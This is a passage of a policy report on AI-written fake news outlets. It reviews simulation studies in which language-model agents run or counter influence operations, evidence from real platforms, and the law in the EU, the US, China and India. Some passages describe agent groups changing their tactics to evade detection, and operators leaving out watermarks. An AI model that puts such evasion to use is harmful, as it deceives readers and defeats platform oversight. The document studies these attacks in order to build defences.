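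X infers the location mainly from IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) reports that X displays a warning if it detects a VPN, and that it exempts government accounts. X made some early errors, such as placing the American YouTuber Hank Green's account in Japan. Fortune (2025) reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, promised accuracy of "nearly 99.99%" after an upgrade. At 99.99%, 100 accounts in every million would still show the wrong place.

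A correct location can mislead too. Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature* reported that an account that presented itself as based in Gaza appeared to be active from Poland. That could mean deception, a VPN or a colleague abroad who helps run the account. An exiled newsroom will normally show a location outside the country it covers. The location is a reason to ask who runs an account, and Fortune noted that there was no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

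### How attackers reach people in simulations

Several research groups have used language-model agents to compare attacks or defences. The doubts described earlier about simulated audiences apply to all of these studies, so their results are more useful for finding weaknesses in a defence than for predicting its effect on people.

Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, built a network of 1,000 accounts and gave an attacker control of between 0 and 45 percent of them. They ran each set-up five times. The study tested no defences, but it shows which tactics a defence would have to deal with.

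The attacker's accounts used one of three tactics. They introduced a new story about immigration, amplified a view that was already popular, or argued against a popular view in replies to posts that expressed it.

| Tactic | Simulated users who saw at least one attacking message | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new story | Low and variable with few attackers; above 80% when attackers held 30% of accounts | Agreement increased only with many attackers |
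| Amplify a popular view | Typically above 80%, even with few attackers | Little more than the increase that happened anyway |
| Reply with counter-arguments | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement with the original view fell instead of rising |

The new false outlet in the first row struggled to find readers, as did most of the exposed networks. The third row is more worrying for a platform, because 40 accounts that joined busy conversations reached almost everyone. Limiting the number of accounts would do little against this tactic. X can also push a post lower in the replies or keep it out of search results, and these measures seem more likely to help.

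The three tactics used different topics, so the results can't show that replying is always the most persuasive. The network had no moderation or recommendation system. "Reach" also meant seeing only one message, which is a low threshold.

The way the researchers measured changes of opinion has a further weakness. They asked the model playing each user five questions before and after exposure, scaled each set of answers to add up to one, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are:

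JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the scaled answers before and after, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two. The result is zero if nothing changes, but it would also be zero if a user's five answers all doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, because the scaling would remove the difference. Buitrago López and colleagues separately tracked average agreement, which doesn't have this problem. The last column of the table is based on that measure.

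### Diluting extreme voices

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, did test defences. Each agent had an opinion between −1 and 1, wrote posts that reflected it and adjusted it after reading others' posts. Polarisation was the variance of these opinions:

P = (1/n) Σ (oᵢ − ō)²,

where *oᵢ* is one agent's opinion, *ō* is the average and *n* is the number of agents. If half the agents are at −0.5 and half at 0.5, *P* is 0.25. If they move to −1 and 1, it rises to 1.

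The researchers turned two, four or six accounts into manipulators by giving them extreme opinions and making them post more. Even these small groups noticeably increased polarisation, especially when their opinions were fixed and they were spread across different communities. The results are averages over ten runs.

One set of defences used selected users as moderators. Neutral moderators always posted balanced material, while contrarian moderators argued against whatever most of their neighbours believed. Contrarians generally worked better against manipulators in highly polarised networks. When there were no manipulators, contrarians could increase polarisation by exposing people with mild opinions to extreme ones, so a platform would need to know an attack was under way before using them.

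The other defences changed the platform for everyone. They added neutral posts or random older posts to people's feeds, created links between strangers, made each recipient ignore half of the posts from agents with strong opinions, or encouraged all users to post more. All reduced the manipulators' effect, but none generally brought polarisation back to where it would have been without the manipulators.

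Encouraging more people to post had a notable effect because it reduced the manipulators' share of posts. In the model, an agent's chance of posting next is its activity level divided by everyone's combined activity. If six manipulators each have an activity level of 1 and 94 other users each have 0.1, the manipulators write 39 percent of the posts. Raising the other users' level to 0.2 cuts that to 24 percent. Doubling how much ordinary people post would be hard on a real platform, and an operator with a language model could easily post more in response.

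The study didn't test removing accounts, which is what platforms usually do once they identify an operation. Its measure also fits only some campaigns. If a network of false outlets succeeded in moving everyone towards the same view, *P* would fall.

Flagging content was not a complete defence either in the simulation by Ren and colleagues described earlier, because the leaderless groups of agents changed their tactics to avoid detection. Testing a defence against an attacker that never adapts will therefore probably make it look better than it is.

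### Fact-checkers, users or both

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of dealing with false posts in a simulation. It began with 50 agents and ran for 40 rounds, with up to two more agents joining each round. About a tenth of the posts were false stories from NewsGuard's database, and the rest came from mainstream news sources.

The first condition had no fact-checking. In the second, agents could attach notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes, as users do with X's Community Notes. In the third, a separate language model acted as a professional fact-checker and removed posts it was at least 90 percent confident were false. The fourth combined notes with the fact-checker and lowered the confidence threshold to 70 percent for posts that had notes.

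Liu and colleagues measured precision, the share of posts identified as false that really were false, and recall, the share of false posts that the system identified. They combined them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The combined system scored best when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with perfect precision, 81 percent recall and an F1 of 0.895. It also came first with DeepSeek-V3, with an F1 of 0.62. With GPT-4o its F1 was 0.64, slightly below the 0.66 of a fact-checker that could search the web and review ten posts a round. The fact-checker alone scored 0.33 when it had no web search and could review only five posts a round.

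Liu and colleagues conclude that moderation both suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with factual news. Their engagement figures support the second claim better than the first. The next table gives the total number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with their proportion of all engagement in brackets.

| Model playing the users | No checks | Community notes | Fact-checker | Both |
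|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 208–428 (3.6–7.4%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Community notes reduced false posts' share of engagement with all three models. The combined system identified false posts best overall but clearly reduced their share of engagement only with Claude. A system can be good at identifying false posts without reducing the attention they get, particularly if it acts after people have responded. Some of the comments may have been corrections, so engagement totals can overstate the harm.

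False news didn't spread faster than real news among the simulated users, whereas earlier research on Twitter found that it did among humans. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious about doubtful posts. In a separate comparison, 204 people and agents modelled on them gave similar numbers of likes and comments, but that doesn't show that the agents would fall for the same stories.

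In the *Watchman*'s case, the larger problem is that fact-checkers look for false claims, and its story about bus fares has none. A note could still help if it told readers that a foreign consultancy runs the paper, but somebody would have to find that out first.

### Evidence from real platforms

Studies of X suggest that community notes reduce the spread of the posts that receive them but often arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut a misleading post's subsequent reposts by almost half, but its total reposts by only about a tenth, because much of the sharing came before the note. Chuai and colleagues found in 2024 that the wider introduction of notes had not significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that the notes were too slow.

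Notes are also attached to individual posts. LKM's network published thousands of articles for small audiences, and volunteers are unlikely to examine a post that hardly anyone has seen. Notes are better suited to the widely shared fabrications of Storm-1516.

Labels reach far more posts. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that "AI info" labels appeared on Facebook more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024. People tapped on them or took some other action about 26 million times, roughly once for every 14,600 appearances. Some people may have read a label without tapping it, so the figure doesn't show how many noticed the labels. But it suggests that very few wanted to know more, and that most people won't read any detail a platform puts behind a label.

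The best-known evidence on removals comes from January 2021, when Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. McCabe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation then declined, even among remaining users who had followed the suspended accounts. They couldn't tell how much of the decline the suspensions caused, because the news changed at the same time. Many of the suspended accounts belonged to real, committed people with large followings, so removing them probably had more effect than removing outlets with no audience would.

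The operations described earlier suggest that false outlets can survive attempts to shut them down. Stop News came back after its ChatGPT accounts were banned, and Doppelganger survived years of exposure and the seizure of its domains. But an operator who loses a social media account also loses its followers and history, so removal does more damage to an outlet that has spent years building an audience than to one that software can replace in an afternoon.

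Platforms also remove legitimate material by mistake. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that in 2026 TikTok took down a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, classing it as violent and criminal behaviour. According to TikTok (2025), automation identifies and takes down more than 85 percent of the content removed for breaking the platform's guidelines, so a small newsroom that contests a removal may first have to deal with an automated system.

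### A register of real outlets

One proposal is to verify that news organisations are real, then give those that pass a badge or recommend them more often. The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by Reporters Without Borders, already lets outlets publish details of their ownership and editorial methods and have outside auditors check them. A register like this would have made things harder for LKM, which would have needed convincing owners, staff and procedures for 70 newsrooms.

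A register of news organisations would not stop every form of deception. The Port St. Joe Star would belong on any register, yet it printed a column by an invented, Iranian-run persona posing as a freelancer. Radio Lengo Songo could also qualify, because it has real premises and journalists.

An audit also takes time and money that a two-person local paper may not have. If platforms give registered outlets an advantage, readers may start to distrust unregistered ones. An exiled newsroom may be unable to publish its address or its reporters' names without endangering their families. It may also have no legal registration in the country it covers, because the government there has banned it.

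The most serious objection is that whoever controls the register could misuse it. A government could admit its friends and exclude its critics, and in the Central African Republic a state-run list might well include Radio Lengo Songo. A platform or private rating company would have similar power with less public accountability. Using several independent certifiers, much as Bluesky has more than one verifier, would reduce the danger, but a weak certifier could undermine the rest. Certifiers should confirm who runs an outlet and leave judgements about its politics to readers. They could also check an exiled newsroom's details privately and publish only the result.

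### Slowing new outlets down

A platform could instead limit how often it recommends a new outlet to people who don't follow it, and lift the limit as the outlet builds up a record. It wouldn't have to prove deception first. The limit would reduce the number of views, which is the part of the earlier persuasion estimate that an operator most needs to increase.

Patient operators can easily outlast a limit based on time alone. The Internet Research Agency kept its local news accounts going for years before it had any apparent use for them, and other operators have bought old domains with a respectable past. A three-month limit would probably have ended before Anthropic disrupted LKM's network. Limits based on popularity encourage operators to buy fake followers.

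The limit would also hold back every honest new outlet. A local paper that started up a month before an election would be hard to find when its reporting mattered most, and an exiled outlet that had to relaunch after losing its accounts would be treated as new. The limit would be fairer if an outlet could end it early by confirming its identity in private, and less harmful if it affected only recommendations, so that followers still saw every post.

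A platform could avoid judging outlets by changing how it ranks everyone's posts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested six such changes on 500 simulated users, with five runs of each. When posts from accounts a user didn't follow were ordered by time instead of popularity, attention was spread much more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, where 0 means everyone has the same number and 1 means one account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the link between extreme political views and influence became stronger.

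Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link but concentrated attention on fewer posts. The study was about polarisation and did not include an influence operation. Ordering posts by time has another drawback when dealing with false outlets, because it rewards accounts that post often, and a language model makes frequent posting easy.

### Naming the owner

Platforms could require accounts that present themselves as news organisations to name their owner and main source of funding. This would address the deception more directly than the other proposals, and would restore something like the wording on ownership and control that Meta dropped. An operator could still name a shell company or a willing local person, but a false declaration would be a clear violation that the platform could act on, even if every article was accurate.

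Public disclosure could endanger the owner of an independent paper in an authoritarian country. Confidential disclosure to the platform is safer, but it creates a file that a government could demand or a hacker could steal. The platform would also have to decide which accounts count as news. A definition broad enough to cover the *Watchman* might also include a resident who posts daily about the council.

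A narrower rule would apply only when an outlet buys political advertising or asks for a news badge. It wouldn't affect someone who only writes about local politics, and an exiled outlet could go without the badge and keep its account. The rule would miss operators who rely on unpaid posts and amplifier accounts, so platforms would still need to look for networks of coordinated accounts.

### What platforms publish about removals

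Google still publishes regular figures on the influence operations it acts against. In its second-quarter bulletin, Google (2026) reported removing 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that criticised one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another. It also blocks websites from Google News and Discover, its feed of suggested articles. PPC Land reported that Google blocked 66 domains linked to Romania in one action in the third quarter of 2025, which is close to the size of LKM's network. Blocking domains in this way would affect false outlets that depend on search more than losing a few social media accounts would.

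Meta publishes its findings about coordinated networks in Adversarial Threat Reports "whenever possible", but notes that they don't cover everything it removes. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) is one of the reports that companies submit under the European Union's code on disinformation, which covers fake accounts, impersonation and paid-for engagement.

Other disclosures are less informative. According to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, more than 96 percent of the content the company removed automatically in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. That figure includes spam, nudity and much else, so it doesn't show how quickly TikTok finds influence operations. The report omits the breakdown by category of content that a California law had required, because a court found those requirements unconstitutional.

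Google's entries are more specific, giving the number of channels, the country they were linked to, the language and the political line. They leave out the number of real viewers, which Google could measure, so outsiders can't tell how many people in Colombia those 110 channels reached.

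## What does the law require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law specifically against posing as a news outlet. A regulator or prosecutor has to show that the operator broke a narrower rule, for example by leaving a label off AI-generated text, spending foreign money on an election or copying a newspaper's trademark. Whether any of these rules applies depends on how the outlet makes its articles, where its operator is based and who funds it.

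### The EU's duty to label AI-generated text

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them professionally. Anthropic is the provider of Claude. An agency that uses Claude to write articles, as LKM did, is a deployer.

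A deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if the deployer publishes it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The deployer doesn't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

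The EU amended the Act just before Article 50 began to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and mostly delayed other duties. Their only change to Article 50 was to give providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI output. That date has passed, so the whole article now applies.

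### An outlet with a fictitious editor

Suppose the foreign consultancy behind the *Tarnbridge Watchman* opens a similar site for a town in Ireland. The site names an editor who doesn't exist, and a model writes its story about a rise in bus fares.

The consultancy is a deployer because it decided to use the model and what to use it for. Its location outside the EU doesn't exempt it, since it aims the articles at Irish readers. Switching to a freely downloadable model wouldn't exempt it either, because the Act's exemption for open-source AI doesn't extend to Article 50.

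The bus story is also the kind of text that needs a label. The European Commission's examples include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The rule would not cover a very short post that conveys no real information.

Under the guidelines, human review should involve someone with relevant knowledge examining the story's substance and, at a minimum, checking its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval aren't enough, and the exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. The hurried checks at Acutus, the site with the AI interviewer, would probably not meet the standard for review. But the consultancy could pay one person to check the five facts in the bus story, and that person would find them all correct.

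The other condition is that a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the article. A fictitious editor can't take legal responsibility, but the consultancy can. Article 50 doesn't require the company to publish its name, but under the guidelines the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find. On that reading, the outlet loses its exemption and has to label the story.

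This seems the better reading, because readers can't hold a hidden company to account, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it. The guidelines also allow an outlet to identify a "function" instead of a person or company, so a site might argue that an email address for "the editor" is enough.

The consultancy could also comply with Article 50 by adding the label, while still hiding its ownership and its client. Article 50 deals with how a text was made, but most of the deception is about who is behind it. Peace Data's freelancers wrote their own articles, so the rule wouldn't have applied to them. *AI-generated journalism* (2024), an academic study of how the Act applies to news, warned that Article 50 might do too little to protect readers from manipulation.

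### Enforcing the duty

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to these authorities, which can fine an offender up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

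An agency with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000 for a violation. LKM's articles would have cost many times that at Peace Data's freelance rates, so a small agency might treat the fine as a business expense, although it could lose clients because of the publicity.

The authority would also have to prove that a model wrote the text. Detector results for many full-length articles would help, and the model maker's records would be stronger evidence. But most of the texts LKM is known to have published don't need labels, because they came out before 2 August 2026.

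### Marks, bots and the code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Deployers who sign it put a label containing the letters "AI" near the headline or at the top of the text. If they rely on the exemption instead, they record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and publish contact details. Established media companies can use their existing editorial procedures (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

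Signing is voluntary. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Lithuanian news site Delfi and several offices of the advertising agency McCann signed the part for deployers. Neither DeepSeek nor xAI, which makes Grok, was on the list.

The marks that providers must add are meant for software rather than readers. In text, a provider can add a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that a matching detector recognises. According to the code, texts shorter than 200 tokens often can't carry a reliable watermark, and most comments by amplifier accounts are shorter than that. An operator with a private model can also leave the watermark out, although this may break the law.

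Under a separate rule in Article 50, providers of AI systems that interact with people must design those systems to tell people they are dealing with AI. The guidelines apply this rule to social media bots and agents, and under them an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. A company that builds such a bot for its own use counts as a provider.

This rule fits an AI interviewer better than the rule on published text does. An AI interviewer that contacted people in the EU would have to say that it was an AI and name whoever it represented. The rule probably doesn't cover an account that only posts headlines and can't respond to anyone.

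### What the EU requires of large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 34 lists harm to elections and public debate among these risks, and requires platforms to consider fake accounts and automated use. Article 35 suggests ways to reduce the risks, including prominent marks on deceptive images, audio and video, but that measure doesn't mention text. Neither article requires a platform to remove an outlet just for hiding its owner.

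The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) shows how the Commission might enforce these duties. The case concerns scam advertisements, and one complaint is that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post them in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could use the same reasoning against a platform that ignored networks of fake newsrooms, but its case would be weaker because the scam advertisements were seen billions of times, while most false outlets have hardly any readers.

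The European Commission's December 2025 decision against X is relevant to accounts that pose as news organisations. The Commission fined X €120 million, of which €45 million was for the paid blue tick, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, as the Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). But it does forbid design that deceives users, and the Commission decided that X was selling a symbol that people understood as proof of identity.

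A committee of the US House of Representatives released the EU's decision on X in January 2026. Fabbri (2026) describes the evidence in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a tick, and a user needed three clicks to find out what the tick meant. X also showed paying subscribers' replies more prominently, so a false outlet that bought a tick was more visible in other people's conversations.

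The decision also criticised X's public record of advertisements. Users couldn't search it by content or by who had paid, and when an advertiser deleted a post, its entry disappeared too. These gaps would have made it harder to investigate an operation like Doppelganger, which often abandoned a page after one advertisement.

X, xAI and Elon Musk appealed in February 2026 against the €120 million fine imposed on X under the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The next month X proposed changes to its verification tick in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). The European Commission has also accepted X's plan for its advertising record and researchers' access to data, as reported in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*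 (2026). A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for auditing the changes. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

### What US federal law covers

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual to register with the Justice Department. They must also label the material they distribute. The Act exempts American-owned news organisations, but not if a foreign backer controls or finances them.

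In September 2024, prosecutors used the Act to charge two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, alleging that they had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The Act applies to work done inside the United States, so it is less useful against someone who runs an American-looking site from Moscow with no helpers in the country. Attorney General Pam Bondi narrowed its use further in February 2025 by telling prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct similar to traditional espionage.

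Election law bans foreigners from spending money to influence American elections. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court read the ban as covering calls to vote for or against a candidate, but not general arguments about political issues. A foreign-funded article that attacks immigration policy without telling anyone how to vote may therefore be legal. American political groups must put their names on paid online advertisements, but not on most unpaid posts.

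Trademark law, which helped prosecutors to seize Doppelganger's domains, doesn't apply to an invented name that resembles nobody else's.

Sanctions can cover invented outlets too, because they target the operator. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies that worked on Doppelganger. That December, it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that researchers have linked to CopyCop, and accused it of helping to run at least 100 false news sites. American companies can't sell hosting or payment services to anyone on the sanctions list. CopyCop kept adding sites in 2025, though sanctions may have made its work less convenient.

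The government has also closed or cut most of the offices that looked for such operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority expire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor in April 2025 and accused it of censoring Americans. Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency put its election disinformation staff on leave. In August 2025, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

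The laws on registration, election spending and sanctions remain in force, but fewer officials are looking for violations. AI companies and platforms that uncover an operation also have fewer federal specialists to give their evidence to.

### State laws

California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot. Under the law, an account is a bot only if almost all of its posts are automated. The law also covers only platforms with at least ten million monthly American visitors, so it wouldn't apply to a fake newspaper's own website.

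More than 20 US states regulate deceptive AI content in election campaigns, mostly images, audio and video. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video, but not text. The FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in February 2026, proposed requiring news organisations to label articles largely written by AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

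### China and India

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader than the EU's. They cover text as well as images, audio and video, and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. AI-generated content must be labelled even if a person has reviewed it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark posts they suspect are AI-generated. An invented outlet would also break China's older rules, which require online news providers to have a government licence.

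India's rules, as amended in February 2026, require labels on realistic AI-generated audio and video. Large platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are AI-generated and check the answers. The rules don't cover text, so they would apply to an AI newsreader but not to an AI-written newspaper.

### Operators abroad, political clients and agencies

An operator who hides their identity and works from abroad can break several of these laws with little risk. The AI Act applies to CopyCop's articles for French readers, but a French regulator can't easily collect a fine from someone in Moscow. Authorities can achieve more by acting against companies within their reach, such as those that sell domains, hosting and advertising to the operator.

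A domestic political client is easier to find but may not have broken any rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that hires an advertising agency isn't a deployer if it leaves the decisions about AI to the agency. The EU's regulation on political advertising, fully in force since October 2025, fills part of this gap. It requires paid political messages to name their sponsor, and bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

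In the United States, a super PAC has to report what it pays a consultancy, but the consultancy generally doesn't have to report which websites it spent the money on. So if a super PAC had paid for Acutus through a consultancy, the super PAC's public filings might not show the payment to Acutus.

Commercial agencies are the most exposed to enforcement because they have registered offices, bank accounts and other clients to lose. Article 50 applies to any deployer based in the EU, so a French agency that published unreviewed AI articles today would have to label them even if its readers were in Congo.

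American law on deceptive business practices could also apply to agencies. In 2019, New York's attorney general settled with Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and views. A federal rule from 2024 bans selling fake followers or views that a buyer will use to look more influential for commercial purposes. The rule probably doesn't cover a million artificial views bought for a prime minister, because their purpose is political.

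### Objections on grounds of free expression

Many people have good reasons to publish anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in the case of a woman who had handed out leaflets opposing a school tax. A law requiring every political website to name its owner would probably fail for the same reason. Supporters of disclosure reply that a company running 70 newsrooms for clients has little in common with one person handing out leaflets. They also point out that the court upheld disclosure rules for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010).

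American law doesn't fully support a distinction between withholding a name and inventing one, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies. A ban on invented identities would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covered only those used to obtain money or to hide illegal foreign spending.

Labelling rules raise a different problem, because they force publishers to say something. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled for the Washington Post and other newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law requiring news sites to publish details of the political advertisements they carried. An American version of Article 50 would probably face a similar challenge. But in *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to label foreign agents' films, so a rule limited to foreign-funded material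 would have a better chance of being upheld.

Labels can also hurt honest publishers. The experiments described earlier found that readers trust a headline less when it carries an AI label, even if the headline is true. A large newspaper can avoid the label by having an editor check each article, but a two-person paper that uses AI to translate council notices may not have time. Defenders of Article 50 can answer that any paper should check what it prints, and that far more honest journalism would carry a label without the exemption. Both points are reasonable, but operators who lie about their editor will probably lie about their use of AI too, so labels will mostly hurt honest publishers.

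Governments can also use rules against deception to silence critics. India's 2026 rules give platforms three hours to remove content after an official order, which leaves little time to challenge the order. China's licensing system would exclude a fake news outlet, but it also excludes independent newspapers. The risk is smaller when a court can review each decision and the rule concerns what the operator concealed rather than what it published.

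American politicians have also accused the EU of censorship. Before the decision against X, Vice President JD Vance said the EU was about to punish the company for not engaging in censorship. The Commission fined X for violations concerning the tick, the advertising record and researchers' access to data, not for any user's opinion. The objection applies more strongly to the duty to reduce risks to public debate, because a platform that fears a fine may remove lawful posts.
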